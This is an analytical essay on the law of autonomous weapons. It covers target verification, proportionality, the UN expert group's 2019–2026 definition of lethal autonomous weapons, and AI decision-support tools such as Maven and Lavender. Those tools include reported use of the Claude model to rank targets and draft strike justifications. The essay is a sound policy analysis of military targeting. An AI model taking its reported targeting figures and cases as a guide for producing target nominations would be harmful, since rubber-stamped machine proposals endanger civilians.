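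Sari also argues from the wording of Article 57, which says who has the duty but not how they must carry it out. He adds that the French text, unlike the English, does not confine the duty to natural persons. This is fairly weak evidence, since the diplomats who negotiated the article in the 1970s probably did not consider whether software could verify a target. His practical test is more useful. Other things being equal, he reads the law as requiring a person to check the target if they could feasibly do so with greater confidence than the machine. If the delay would remove almost all of the military advantage, and the machine is good enough, he would let the machine perform all four elements.

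The ICRC also thinks the user's duties continue after launch, which narrows the disagreement. The law requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if they learn that it would be unlawful. The ICRC therefore wants people to be able to monitor a weapon and deactivate it in time. A weapon that does not allow this should have an effective way to destroy or disable itself. The remaining dispute is whether a machine may complete the verification when nobody is watching.

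### What follows for proportionality

The rule of proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Both the harm and the advantage depend on the target and its surroundings. Sari argues that the rule applies only once there is a specific military objective, so an operator who leaves the choice of target to a weapon can't complete the assessment before launch.

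The ICRC requires the operator to consider every possible strike in advance. Suppose a weapon is equally likely to attack any of ten enemy radars. Nine stand in empty fields. The tenth is on the roof of a block of flats, and an attack on it would kill thirty civilians. The ten possible strikes would kill three civilians on average, which a commander might consider acceptable. Under the ICRC's rule the average is irrelevant, and if thirty deaths would be excessive, the commander must exclude the tenth radar or not launch.

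If several weapons attack radars as part of a single operation against an air defence system, the ICRC allows the commander to count each strike's contribution to that operation when assessing the strike's military advantage. The commander needs to assess unconnected strikes separately.

The wording of the rule gives the ICRC some support, because it prohibits *launching* a disproportionate attack, which suggests a decision that someone makes beforehand. Sari would answer that no attack on a specific objective exists until the weapon has found one. If he is right, commanders still have to arrange for a proportionality assessment after launch, and he sees three ways to do so:

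- The weapon can send its sensor data to a person, who makes the assessment. This will almost certainly slow the attack down.
- The weapon can make the assessment itself. Sari doubts that present AI systems can make the value judgements this requires.
- The weapon can break off whenever it detects possible harm to civilians. This demands less of the software but would severely limit the weapon's usefulness, since there is often some civilian property nearby.

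The third option is probably the safest for a weapon that has lost contact with its operator. It still depends on the weapon recognising civilians and their property, and many sensors would not detect a family inside a house.

### A lorry hunted for thirty minutes

A hypothetical example shows what can go wrong between the last human judgement and the strike. At 10:00 an operator watches soldiers load mortar shells into a white delivery lorry that the army has requisitioned. The lorry is a military objective while the army uses it this way. The operator launches a weapon that carries a profile of the lorry and can search for thirty minutes without further contact. The lorry drives off before the weapon arrives.

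| Time | What changes | What it reopens |
|---|---|---|
| 10:04 | Trees hide the lorry and the sensors lose it | Picking out the target, because the next white lorry may be a different one |
| 10:10 | A similar lorry enters the area, carrying families who are fleeing | Gathering information and picking out the target |
| 10:15 | Smoke blurs the weapon's camera | Judging reliability |
| 10:20 | The soldiers unload the shells and return the lorry to its owner | Gathering information and legal characterisation |
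| 10:25 | The lorry, if it still carries shells, stops beside a clinic | None of the four, but someone must reassess proportionality |

The operator's judgement might be entirely correct at 10:00 but wrong in several ways by 10:30. The weapon could detect some of these changes. It might detect that its camera had become unreliable and abort the attack. It would be much less likely to detect that the shells were gone, because the lorry would look the same.

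Mistaken identity also becomes more likely as time passes. At 40 kilometres per hour, the lorry could be 3.3 kilometres away after five minutes and 20 kilometres away after thirty. The circle that might contain it grows 36-fold, from about 35 to about 1,260 square kilometres. Suppose the weapon recognises the right lorry 95 per cent of the time and wrongly accepts one in a hundred similar lorries. If the smaller circle contains five similar lorries, about 95 per cent of the weapon's matches there will be correct. If the larger circle contains 36 times as many, or 180, only about 35 per cent will be. Roads and hills would change these figures, but software that is reliable five minutes after launch can become unreliable by thirty minutes.

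A tank would be an easier target to hunt, because it would remain a military objective even without ammunition and fewer civilian vehicles would resemble it. The ICRC draws a similar contrast between an enemy submarine with a distinctive signature and utility trucks that both soldiers and fleeing civilians use. The ICRC's proposed treaty would forbid an autonomous weapon from hunting the lorry, because only its use makes it a military objective.

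Now suppose the weapon sends the operator an image at 10:29 and waits for approval, as at Sharkey's level 3. The operator could see the clinic, notice the smoke and perhaps recognise from a dent or number plate that it was the wrong lorry. But the image would not show whether the shells were still inside. A recent human judgement corrects many errors, but only those the person has the information to detect. Under Sari's test, the law would probably require this check if the link worked and the delay were short.

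### Homing munitions and Amoroso and Tamburrini's answer

Scharre objects that a strict standard would rule out homing torpedoes and missiles, which militaries have used for decades with little controversy. Crews often can't stop these weapons after launch, so most of them would fail if the law required a person to judge the target at the moment of impact. Phalanx would also fail, because it has to fire at an incoming missile before a person could assess it.

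Amoroso and Tamburrini accept much of this criticism, citing a 2015 paper by Horowitz and Scharre. They think a single strict formula for all weapons risks banning some whose lawfulness nobody has yet disputed. They propose varying the required control according to the weapon and its use. Control must serve the same three purposes in every case: to stop malfunctions from harming civilians, to ensure that somebody is legally responsible, and to leave decisions about people's lives and property to a moral agent.

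The normal requirement would be level 1 or 2 on Sharkey's scale, so a person would choose every target. States could agree on exceptions in the form of "if-then" rules. The "if" part would describe the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part would state the level of control.

They suggest level 3 for planned attacks on known targets, because people have already made the targeting decision. The same level could apply on the high seas or in deserts without civilians, where the person who approves each attack could still check whether anyone had surrendered. Level 4 would be acceptable only for purely defensive weapons, such as Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, when they protect people from incoming rockets and shells. If a weapon can loiter, learn or operate in a swarm, that would count in favour of level 1 or 2, because it makes the weapon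 less predictable. They would allow level 5 only within very tight limits.

Most homing munitions pass this test easily. If a crew chooses a ship and fires a torpedo that locks on to it, Amoroso and Tamburrini put the weapon at level 1, even though nobody can recall it. They count the decision to fire as the last human judgement and accept a gap before impact, provided the munition only pursues what the crew chose. That answers Scharre's objection for ordinary torpedoes and missiles, but their rules set no time limit on the gap. An anti-radiation missile's flight of four and a half minutes seems acceptable, while thirty minutes of searching for a lorry is probably too long.

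Two of their rules could also conflict. If engineers gave Phalanx software that learned from experience, its defensive role would support level 4 and its learning would support level 1 or 2. A crew could not choose targets one by one in the seconds before a missile hit the ship. The states that negotiated the exceptions would have to either ban the software or accept less control over it.

Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that states might have to tell one another which weapons they want to exempt, and why. They also mention a proposal by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann that states keep a record of every engagement and give it to an international body if there is evidence of illegal autonomous operation. For the lorry, the record could include the image on the operator's screen, the time of approval and the time of impact. If the state handed over the complete record, investigators could see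 how long before impact the last human judgement was made and what it was based on.

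## What counts as selecting a target in the United Nations talks

States have to agree on which weapons the rules would cover before they can negotiate exceptions. They have discussed this in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) drafts the text by consensus, so a single government can block it.

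The group's drafts define these weapons by a short list of functions, and selecting a target is always among them. Governments have disagreed about how much of an attack "selecting" covers, and about whether a weapon must perform every function on the list by itself or only one. Both disputes affect weapons that armed forces already own.

### The Red Cross and the critical functions

The ICRC introduced the term "critical functions" in 2014 for the functions that raise legal and moral concerns. It wanted to separate these from navigation, communications and self-checks, which weapons had long automated with little objection. Sari reports that the ICRC's first list consisted of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. Acquiring corresponds roughly to the find and fix steps of the kill chain, and the other three to track, target and engage.

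In April 2015 the ICRC reduced the list to two functions, selecting and attacking, by widening the first. Selecting a target now meant searching for or detecting it, identifying it and tracking it. The ICRC's 2018 wording also put "select" at the end of this list, so the verb appeared in its own definition, with a wide sense covering the steps from find to target and a narrow sense covering only the decision. Switzerland adopted the formula word for word. But four days after its April 2015 statement, the ICRC itself listed identifying, selecting and attacking as three separate functions.

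The wide sense makes evasion harder, because a government can't exempt a weapon by saying it only "detects" or "tracks". But the formula leaves open how many of the parts a weapon has to perform. If a lookout spots a hostile boat and a machine then tracks and attacks it, the lookout and the machine have each done part of the selecting in the wide sense.

### Britain separates detecting from selecting

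The United Kingdom took a narrower view in April 2018. It told the expert group that systems such as Phalanx can detect a target from parameters a controller has specified, but can't both detect and select one by their own reasoning. It considered automated detection technically feasible and less troubling than automated selection.

The distinction is sensible, and the Pentagon's 2012 definition of target selection supports it, but it is harder to apply to Phalanx. If Phalanx doesn't select its targets because people set its parameters, then neither does Harpy, since people load the radar signals it will accept. By that reasoning, hardly any existing weapon selects its targets. Britain could reply that Phalanx's parameters are so narrow that the gun has nothing to choose. But if two missiles approach a ship together, the gun has to fire at one first, and in automatic operation no person decides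 which.

### AND and OR

In 2019 the expert group adopted its first agreed conclusion on the subject, which named autonomy in the "identification, selection or engagement of a target" as an essential characteristic of these weapons. This wording made identification a separate function from selection, and the word "or" led to the second dispute.

Under the *cumulative* reading, a weapon is autonomous only if it performs all three functions by itself: identifying, selecting and engaging targets. Under the *disjunctive* reading, performing any one of them by itself is enough. Each function can be automated or not, which gives eight combinations. The cumulative reading covers one of these, and the disjunctive reading covers the seven in which at least one function is automated.

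Four invented systems show what this means in practice:

- **A camera tower.** Software scans a road and marks vehicles that match a profile of enemy armoured cars. A soldier chooses one and fires the tower's gun by remote control. Only identification is automated.
- **A homing bomb.** A pilot finds a tank, recognises it and decides to attack it, and the bomb steers itself to the tank. Only engagement is automated.
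- **A shared salvo.** An analyst identifies ten parked rocket launchers, and a commander fires four missiles at them. The missiles settle among themselves which four launchers to hit, so selection and engagement are automated.
- **A hunter.** A drone searches a valley for vehicles that match a profile, chooses one and strikes it. All three functions are automated.

The table shows which of them would count as autonomous weapons under each successive wording, if "identify" means recognising what kind of thing a target is.

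| Wording | Combinations covered, of 8 | Tower | Bomb | Salvo | Hunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification, selection or engagement (2019) | 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Identify and/or select, and engage (November 2024) | 3 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Select and engage (May 2025) | 1 or 2 | No | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Identify, select and engage (December 2025) | 1 | No | No | No | Yes |

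The disjunctive reading, under which one autonomous function is enough, is too broad for most purposes. It treats the tower as an autonomous weapon even though a soldier picks the target and pulls the trigger. Sari maintains that no wording put to the group ever made engagement optional, but the 2019 "or", taken literally, did. The governments that agreed to it may only have meant to list where autonomy can occur.

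The cumulative reading has the opposite fault, because it excludes too much. Suppose the hunter's maker has an operator confirm that each image shows an armoured car, and the drone alone then decides which cars to attack. Because a person now identifies the cars, the hunter falls outside the category, even though nobody has chosen its targets. The November 2024 wording would still cover the hunter, because it required a weapon to engage the target and perform at least one of the other two functions.

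Governments sometimes lost track of which word they had agreed to. At the first session of 2025, those that wanted "and" cited the 2019 conclusion in support, although that conclusion uses "or".

### How "identify" left the draft and came back

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, began circulating a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it after each round of talks. The version of August 2024 covered a system that could identify, select and engage a target "or support the accomplishment of these tasks". That phrase might have included decision-support software that applies no force. The November version removed it and added "and/or".

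In May 2025 the chair removed "identify". He reasoned that a weapon normally has to identify a target before selecting it, so "select" already included identification. The change returned the group to roughly the ICRC's 2015 position. Many delegations liked the shorter wording because it left fewer loopholes. Others said that identification and selection are distinct phases of targeting, and feared the change would make it harder to distinguish autonomous weapons from other weapons.

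*CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that follows the talks, shows why some governments did not fear a broad definition. At the September 2025 session, France wanted the characterisation to stay broad, and several delegations stressed that including a weapon in it does not prohibit that weapon, since prohibitions belong in a separate part of the text.

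The ICRC proposed bringing "identify" back, reversing its earlier practice. Under its proposed definition, a system identifies a target when it scans its surroundings and matches a person or object against a target profile set beforehand. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, restored the verb but left out the definition. It described a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in these tasks.

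Adding a verb can widen a disjunctive definition, which a weapon meets by doing any one of the listed actions, but can only narrow a cumulative one, which requires all of them. A government could have argued that its weapon fell outside the definition because its engineers had written the target profile and so had done part of the identifying. The December text blocked this argument with a subparagraph stating that a weapon still counts even if an operator sets the parameters of its targets. The subparagraph also rules out the British reasoning about Phalanx.

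### Five meanings of "identify"

Without a definition, the verb still has several meanings. Sari finds at least five in the group's debates. For a weapon that hunts mobile rocket launchers, identifying could mean:

1. detecting that some object is there;
2. confirming that the object is the particular launcher that the weapon was sent to attack;
3. matching the object with a stored profile of launchers;
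4. drawing up that profile before the weapon leaves;
5. deciding that the launcher is a lawful military objective.

The number of weapons in the category depends on which of these meanings is used. Under the first, nearly every weapon with a sensor identifies targets. Under the fourth, no weapon identifies targets without people, because people perform that task. The fifth requires a legal judgement, which Sari reports people make before launching a weapon like Harpy, so a cumulative definition built on it would exclude Harpy. The third meaning gives the most workable category, and Sari considers it the dominant one. The subparagraph on parameters also supports the third meaning, since a weapon that uses a profile written by people identifies targets only if identifying means the later matching to that profile.

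If "identify" is a separate verb, "select" has to mean something else. Sari suggests that identification produces information about what a thing is, whereas selection commits the attacker to one course of action over others. He finds the same usage in Additional Protocol I, which refers to selecting among several military objectives, and in a 2019 judgment of the International Criminal Court, which mentions selecting a target alongside deciding on the attack.

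Like the Pentagon's 2012 definition, this one does not easily fit weapons that attack whatever matches their profile. A government might claim that such a weapon identifies and engages targets but never selects them. But on Sari's account, Harpy treats a match as approval to attack, so it does select targets, even though its makers merged selection with identification. To be safe, drafters could state in the definition that treating a match as approval to attack counts as selection.

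### The exclusion for targets that people have chosen

In March 2026 some delegations objected that the definition might now cover fire-and-forget and homing missiles. On 5 March a sentence was added to the draft to exclude a system when the people responsible for an attack choose its specific targets. By 5 June the sentence applied when personnel "planning, deciding upon, or carrying out the attack" determine "the specific target or group ...". The sentence before it kept the rule on parameters, so a weapon still meets the definition if people have determined only a set of potential targets or their characteristics.

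The exclusion follows Scharre and Horowitz's criterion closely. It also applies when planners choose the target, and the June wording sets no limit on the time between that choice and the strike. The definition therefore excludes a cruise missile that flies for several hours to a chosen bunker.

Delegates spent the last week of talks on details of wording. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the session on 31 August, records the chair's proposal to write "specific group of targets". He avoided "group of specific targets" because it would have treated every member of the group as an individual target. The United States thought the extra "specific" was redundant but would accept it. Türkiye would discuss changes to the paragraph only if the exclusion was kept in full.

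At the same session, Italy said that a weapon must be autonomous in all three functions. France understood the text to exclude systems with autonomy in only one part of the process and systems for which a human does the targeting. Both countries treated the functions as cumulative requirements. France had wanted a wide definition a year earlier, which is consistent with its later position because a definition can require all three functions and still cover many kinds of weapon.

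On 4 September, a few hours before the group adopted its report, the chair explained for the record what a "specific group" means. According to a United Nations transcript, also machine-made, he gave the example of a particular formation that personnel have identified. He distinguished this from a category within which the weapon itself determines what to attack, and said a weapon used that way remains within the definition. "All the air defence radars in this province" would therefore not count as a specific group. His explanation closes a gap in the Pentagon's 2012 definitions, at least for governments that accept it.

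Some real weapons are harder to classify. CNAS (2021), a US think tank, describes an American missile, ATACMS, designed to fly up to 190 miles and release submunitions over a group of targets that people had selected. Each submunition could then search for an armoured vehicle and attack it without human intervention. The exclusion would apply if staff had identified a particular column of vehicles, even though nobody had matched submunitions to individual vehicles. The shared salvo is excluded for the same reason.

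The chair's explanation does not cover cases in which a submunition strikes something outside the group, such as a vehicle that joined the column while the missile was in flight.

### The text adopted in September 2026

"The UN definition" may refer to any of several documents. UNODA (2026), the United Nations' disarmament office, lists a rolling text of 5 June, a draft report of 7 July, suggestions from the chair on paragraph 25 dated 31 August, a revised draft of 3 September and the final report. Paragraph 25 contains the definition, which the group calls a characterisation.

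Lundgren and Wood quote the central words of the definition from the final report. A lethal autonomous weapon system is one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". It must be able to engage the target "in a way that results in loss of life", and to do all three steps "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

News reports describe the weapons more loosely. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report on the agreement of 128 countries, said the text was not yet public and described weapons that select targets and use force against them. Anews, a Turkish broadcaster, later wrote of systems that select and engage targets. Neither description includes identification or loss of life, so a reader could mistake the adopted text for the May 2025 draft.

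The June version did not include the phrase about loss of life. The ICRC (2026) had called that version "workable and principled" and asked states not to reduce its scope. The United States wanted the definition to mention lethal force and to say "human being" instead of "human", and it got something close to both. It failed to remove a reference to the "characteristics" of potential targets, which it considered unclear and redundant. South Africa had proposed "positively identify" to make the definition more demanding, but the adopted wording says only "identifying". That is probably fortunate, because a government might have claimed that a weapon with unreliable recognition never positively identified anything and so fell outside the rules.

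How much the new phrase narrows the definition depends on what "capable" applies to. If a weapon had to be *intended* to kill, Harpy and Phalanx might fall outside the definition, since their targets are radars and missiles. The chair ruled out that reading on 4 September. He said that "is capable of" applies to everything after it, including the manner of engagement, and that the group had considered and rejected tests based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. The transcript records no objection, but his explanation is not part of the text.

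Lundgren and Wood consider the result far too broad, because a system designed to attack only equipment can still kill someone, for example if debris from an intercepted target falls on a town. Their example is sound, and the phrase, as the chair reads it, seems to exclude little apart from equipment such as radar jammers. This breadth would be a serious fault if the rules banned every weapon within the definition, but it matters less if they only restrict how most of those weapons are used.

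### A homing missile, Phalanx, Harpy and a mine

Applied to real weapons, the adopted text settles some old disputes and leaves others open.

The definition excludes the homing missile when its crew fire it at a ship they have detected and chosen. If the crew fired it towards an area where they merely expected enemy ships, they would have determined only a category of target, and the definition would cover the missile. The United States told the group in 2025 that operators generally fire such missiles when they expect the seeker to lock on to the intended target. The exclusion depends on this being true in each attack.

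Phalanx meets the definition because it can perform all three functions without an operator's help. Neither the crew's choice of criteria nor the gun's defensive purpose exempts it. The crew can switch it off, but the definition depends on whether a system can act without intervention, so it covers weapons with a human on the loop as well as those with a human out of the loop. Like the American definition, it presumably also covers Patriot even when an operator approves every launch.

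Harpy is the clearest case, because its operators determine only a category of target. People may be working at the radar it attacks, so the attack can cause loss of life. But if a headquarters locates one radar and sends Harpy against that radar alone, the exclusion would seem to apply, although the weapon's capabilities have not changed. The main sentence of paragraph 25 concerns what a weapon *can* do, while the exclusion depends on what people have done before a given attack. An official reviewing a weapon before anyone has used it would therefore have to consider every way forces might use it.

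Mines are the most difficult of the four. The soldier who lays a mine has not determined who will set it off, so the exclusion for chosen targets does not cover it. According to Sari, the group still widely regards mines as outside the definition, because an earlier protocol already regulates them and because a typical mine reacts to a stimulus without discriminating or choosing. The second reason works for a mine that explodes under any sufficient weight, if identifying a target means matching it against a profile. It works less well for a sea mine that responds only to the sound of certain ships, because that mine compares what it senses with a stored pattern. The earlier protocol also does not apply to anti-ship mines at sea. States that want to exclude all mines would do better to name them explicitly.

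### Sari's division of labour

In three of these four cases, the result depended mostly on what people had settled before the attack, and much less on the verbs or the word "and". Sari, writing before the September session, draws a similar conclusion from the drafts. He would shift the definition's emphasis from the connecting words to the division of labour between operator and system.

His reason is that people always take part in identifying and selecting targets. They choose the category of target, write the profile and decide what forces must never attack. If "without human intervention" applied to the whole process, no weapon would meet the description. The question is then which parts people have completed and which they have left to the machine.

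Sari describes three arrangements. At one extreme, the machine would run the entire selection process, from discovering a possible target to validating it. He considers this unrealistic for a deployed weapon, which lacks a headquarters' computing power and intelligence. Commentators often cite the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition that a United Nations panel reported in use in Libya in 2020 and described as having a "fire, forget and find" capability, but the panel's account does not show that the weapon itself developed or validated its targets. At the other extreme, people choose a particular target and the weapon only has to reach it. In between, people choose a category, and the weapon finds a member of it and attacks. Harpy and the hunter both belong to this middle group.

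The proposal handles the hunter's extra button well. An operator who confirms that each image shows an armoured car has taken over one task, but the drone still decides which cars to attack. A definition based on the division of labour would reflect this split, whereas a strictly cumulative one would no longer classify the weapon as autonomous.

Like a step table, it doesn't by itself determine whether a weapon falls under the rules, so negotiators still have to choose which division decides that. The exclusion in paragraph 25 is one such division, based on whether people have determined the specific target or group. States could choose another, for instance by also requiring that someone had observed the target within the past hour.

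### What the November 2026 conference decided

The expert group sent its report to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November 2026. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a September preparatory meeting, the chair explained that the group asked the conference to endorse its work and decide how to continue. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol, while Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

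The conference gave the experts two more years. Anews reports that they are to develop an instrument and recommend in 2028 whether it should become a binding protocol. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reports that the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate", and that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. The definition in paragraph 25 could also change. The chair called the paragraph a working characterisation, and Türkiye noted for the record that one of its subparagraphs leaves room for future understandings.

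## Whether approving a target proposed by software is a human decision

The United Nations definition excludes a weapon when personnel have determined its specific target, but it sets no standard for how they do so. Suppose software searches satellite images, marks 400 vehicles as enemy rocket launchers, ranks them and proposes the first. An officer looks at the screen and approves, and an aircraft bombs the vehicle's coordinates. Under the usual test, a human selected the target, even though the software had left out everything else in the images and ranked the other 399 vehicles lower, and the officer considered only the one it proposed.

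Software that proposes targets is a decision-support system, which Sari describes as producing assessments, predictions and recommendations but no physical effects. Before the present tools came into use, people were already worrying about how staff would treat such recommendations. In September 2021 the US Air Force said that it had for the first time used AI to help identify a target in a live operation, and that human intelligence staff still made the final decision. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The AI-enhanced kill chain* (2022) asked whether such staff were merely approving what the software recommended.

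A table of human involvement at each step helps only a little here. If analysts can reject what the software finds, humans are on the loop for the bomb's find, fix and track steps, in the loop for target and assess, and out of the loop for engage. The AMRAAM's row differs only at find and fix, where a pilot is in the loop, and a single label for each weapon would hide even that difference.

### What Maven, Habsora and Lavender do

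Maven began in 2017 as an experiment to help American analysts search drone video. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that it now combines satellite images with intelligence on enemy troops and information on deployments, and offers commanders options for striking a target. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Anthropic's language model Claude ranks targets within Maven and drafts a legal justification for each strike.

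Military Times also reports, from Defense Department data, that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time. That figure doesn't show how many of the proposals that reach a commander are wrong, because it may include objects that Maven misses altogether, and because analysts can discard bad identifications.

Israel first used Habsora, or the Gospel, in an operation in 2021. Common Dreams explains that Habsora marks buildings and structures, while a second tool, Lavender, marks people. The Conversation describes a third, Where's Daddy?, which reportedly tracks people Lavender has marked and alerts the military when they return home. The tool belongs to the track step, but it also affects harm to civilians, because a strike on someone who has just come home may kill the family too.

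Official accounts of the Israeli tools conflict with press accounts. The Israeli military calls reports that the tools select targets autonomously "completely false" (IDF 2024, last updated 19 October 2026). The table shows the steps of the kill chain at which the three main tools are used, and lists official and press accounts separately.

| Tool | Steps | Press accounts | Official accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
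| Maven | Find, fix, track, and staff work for target | Classifies and ranks targets, recommends weapons, drafts legal justifications (Military Times) | Turns an observed threat into options for a commander (a Pentagon demonstration, described by Newsmax) |
| Habsora | Find and fix, for objects | Generates targets "almost automatically" (The Conversation) | Suggests objects for an analyst to research (IDF) |
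| Lavender | Find and fix, for people | Puts people on a kill list (Common Dreams) | Organises existing intelligence in a database (IDF) |

None of the three carries out the engage step. In Sari's example, Habsora reportedly checks whether a suspicious telephone is at the same place as a particular address before it alerts anyone. This is a useful check on whether two sources agree, but it can't establish who is holding the telephone or whether the original suspicion was sound. Sari thinks that judging the credibility of a piece of intelligence is harder to automate than matching records, so a human reviewer should have the most to contribute there.

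### The dispute over how officers used Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call described how the Israeli army used Lavender to identify people to kill (Fortune, 2024). Their reporter, Yuval Abraham, had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. Democracy Now!, which interviewed Abraham, reported that Lavender's list included up to 37,000 Palestinians.

According to an account quoted in Longreads (2024), early in the war the army allowed officers to adopt target lists from the Lavender software without thoroughly checking why it had marked someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One source normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the person was male. Lavender was known to make errors in about 10 per cent of cases and occasionally marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups.

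At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. If the error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the names would be wrong. Nobody outside the army knows whether it did, or how many of the listed people the officers approved for attack. The short review time may matter less than what the officer checked, because confirming that a target is a man doesn't reveal whether the software marked the wrong person.

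The IDF rejects this account. IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* quotes a statement from the time in which the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives. In a longer statement, the IDF says that Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers may attack, and that officers can't rely solely on a person's inclusion in the database.

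The IDF also describes three human decisions before a strike. A trained analyst examines the intelligence independently and identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to attack. The commander must assess each strike individually for expected military advantage and civilian harm. The AI Incident Database records an earlier statement, from November 2023, in which the IDF acknowledged using automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". A fast pace is compatible with careful review of each target, provided there were enough reviewers.

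The accounts may conflict partly because the army required an independent examination that hurried officers skipped. But they also disagree about the rules, since Abraham's sources say that the army did not require thorough checks. The 20-second figure comes from one unnamed source and may not be typical. The IDF has an interest in denying the claim, and it gives no figures for how long its analysts took or how many suggestions they rejected. Its records could probably settle the matter, but it hasn't published them.

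### The war with Iran and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. Newsmax cites an estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that American forces were hitting 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

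One reviewer working for 24 hours would have had 86 seconds for each of 1,000 targets, while ten working in parallel would have had over 14 minutes per target. The number of reviewers is not public, and staff may have prepared many of the first day's targets long before. The pace of the strikes therefore doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target.

Claims about staffing give a slightly better idea of how long people spend on each target. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which builds Maven, says that 50 to 100 people needed six months to plan about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the Iran war, he says, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Even at 12 hours a day, that is about five minutes per target. Sankar was promoting his company's product. He was also describing planning,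 so other people may have spent more time on approval. But if his claim is roughly right, the approving officers received files on which a planner had spent very little time.

On the first day, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports that at least 168 people were killed, including more than 100 children under 12. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval installation and had once been inside its perimeter, but by 2016 a wall separated the two.

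Sources who had heard preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had created the coordinates using outdated intelligence. Former officials told Semafor that humans were to blame, because people had maintained the outdated data that went into Maven. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether AI had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified the target. They had received no explanation by 24 March, according to Military Times.

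So the strike is not good evidence that software chose the school, but it does show what an approval can miss. A reviewer who checked the coordinates against the same outdated file would have found that they matched, however long they spent checking. The school had its own website and was active on social media, so someone who searched outside the targeting data could have found it.

An officer who reviews targets one at a time, asking whether each is lawful and worth a bomb, might also approve all 13,000 without anybody asking whether 13,000 strikes would achieve the war's aims. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that these systems serve mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports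 that some critics at a hearing in Washington on 16 September also doubted that checks on individual targets can keep up with the software.

### What the Anthropic dispute left out

Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of American newspaper reports, reports that hours before the bombing of Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and called the company a supply-chain risk. It adds that the Pentagon kept using Claude in Maven because it could not easily remove the model during a war, and that Anthropic later filed two federal lawsuits.

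Anthropic's refusal concerned weapons that attack without a person, so it applied mainly to the target and engage steps. It did not prevent Claude from ranking targets for an officer to approve, which Military Times reports Claude was doing. If Claude ranked a thousand targets and an officer approved each one in seconds, no weapon would be fully autonomous in the usual sense. Like the American and United Nations definitions, the company's limit did not restrict the earlier steps.

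Michael Horowitz worked with Scharre on the definitions and later oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09. In Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a podcast interview, he agrees with Anthropic that large language models are not ready to control weapons. But he says the Pentagon wasn't using them that way or discussing it, and he objects to the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" because he thinks nobody knows what it means.

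Horowitz also discusses the distinction between software that runs on remote servers and software that runs on the weapon. An autonomous weapon generally can't depend on a data link, so a model that runs only on remote servers can't control one. A company can therefore keep its model out of autonomous weapons fairly easily by offering it only through remote servers. Staff at a headquarters, which does have a data link, can still use the model to find and rank targets.

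He considers this second use the greater danger. He worries most about senior leaders who trust a system like Maven more than its reliability justifies, a tendency known as automation bias. Troops in the field have training and set procedures to guard against it, but Horowitz points out that these don't necessarily apply to their superiors. (ARI, an American policy group, argued similarly in April 2026 that nominal supervision turns into "rubber-stamping" when people have little time and trust the machine.)

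### What an officer needs in order to decide

An officer's approval is a decision only if the officer could have refused for a good reason. Bode and Watts (2021) studied 28 air defence systems in *Meaning-less Human Control* and concluded that operators need to understand the situation, how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, and that they need to be able to question its choices. Operators should also be able to stop an attack. An officer who approves proposals from software therefore needs enough time, information from outside the software, and authority to refuse. Refusals are evidence that the officer has all three.

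ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. The exceptions are necessary, because Bode and Watts report that several short-range air defence systems take about six seconds from detecting a target to firing at it. But five seconds would be far too low a minimum for approving nominations at a headquarters. The officer who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each Lavender target took four times that long. A better minimum would depend on what the officer has to check, and might be several minutes for a building in a town.

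The reviewer needs independent information that could contradict the proposal, such as a recent image or a report that the software did not use. The software's confidence score doesn't count, because it is based on the same data as the proposal and can reflect the same mistake.

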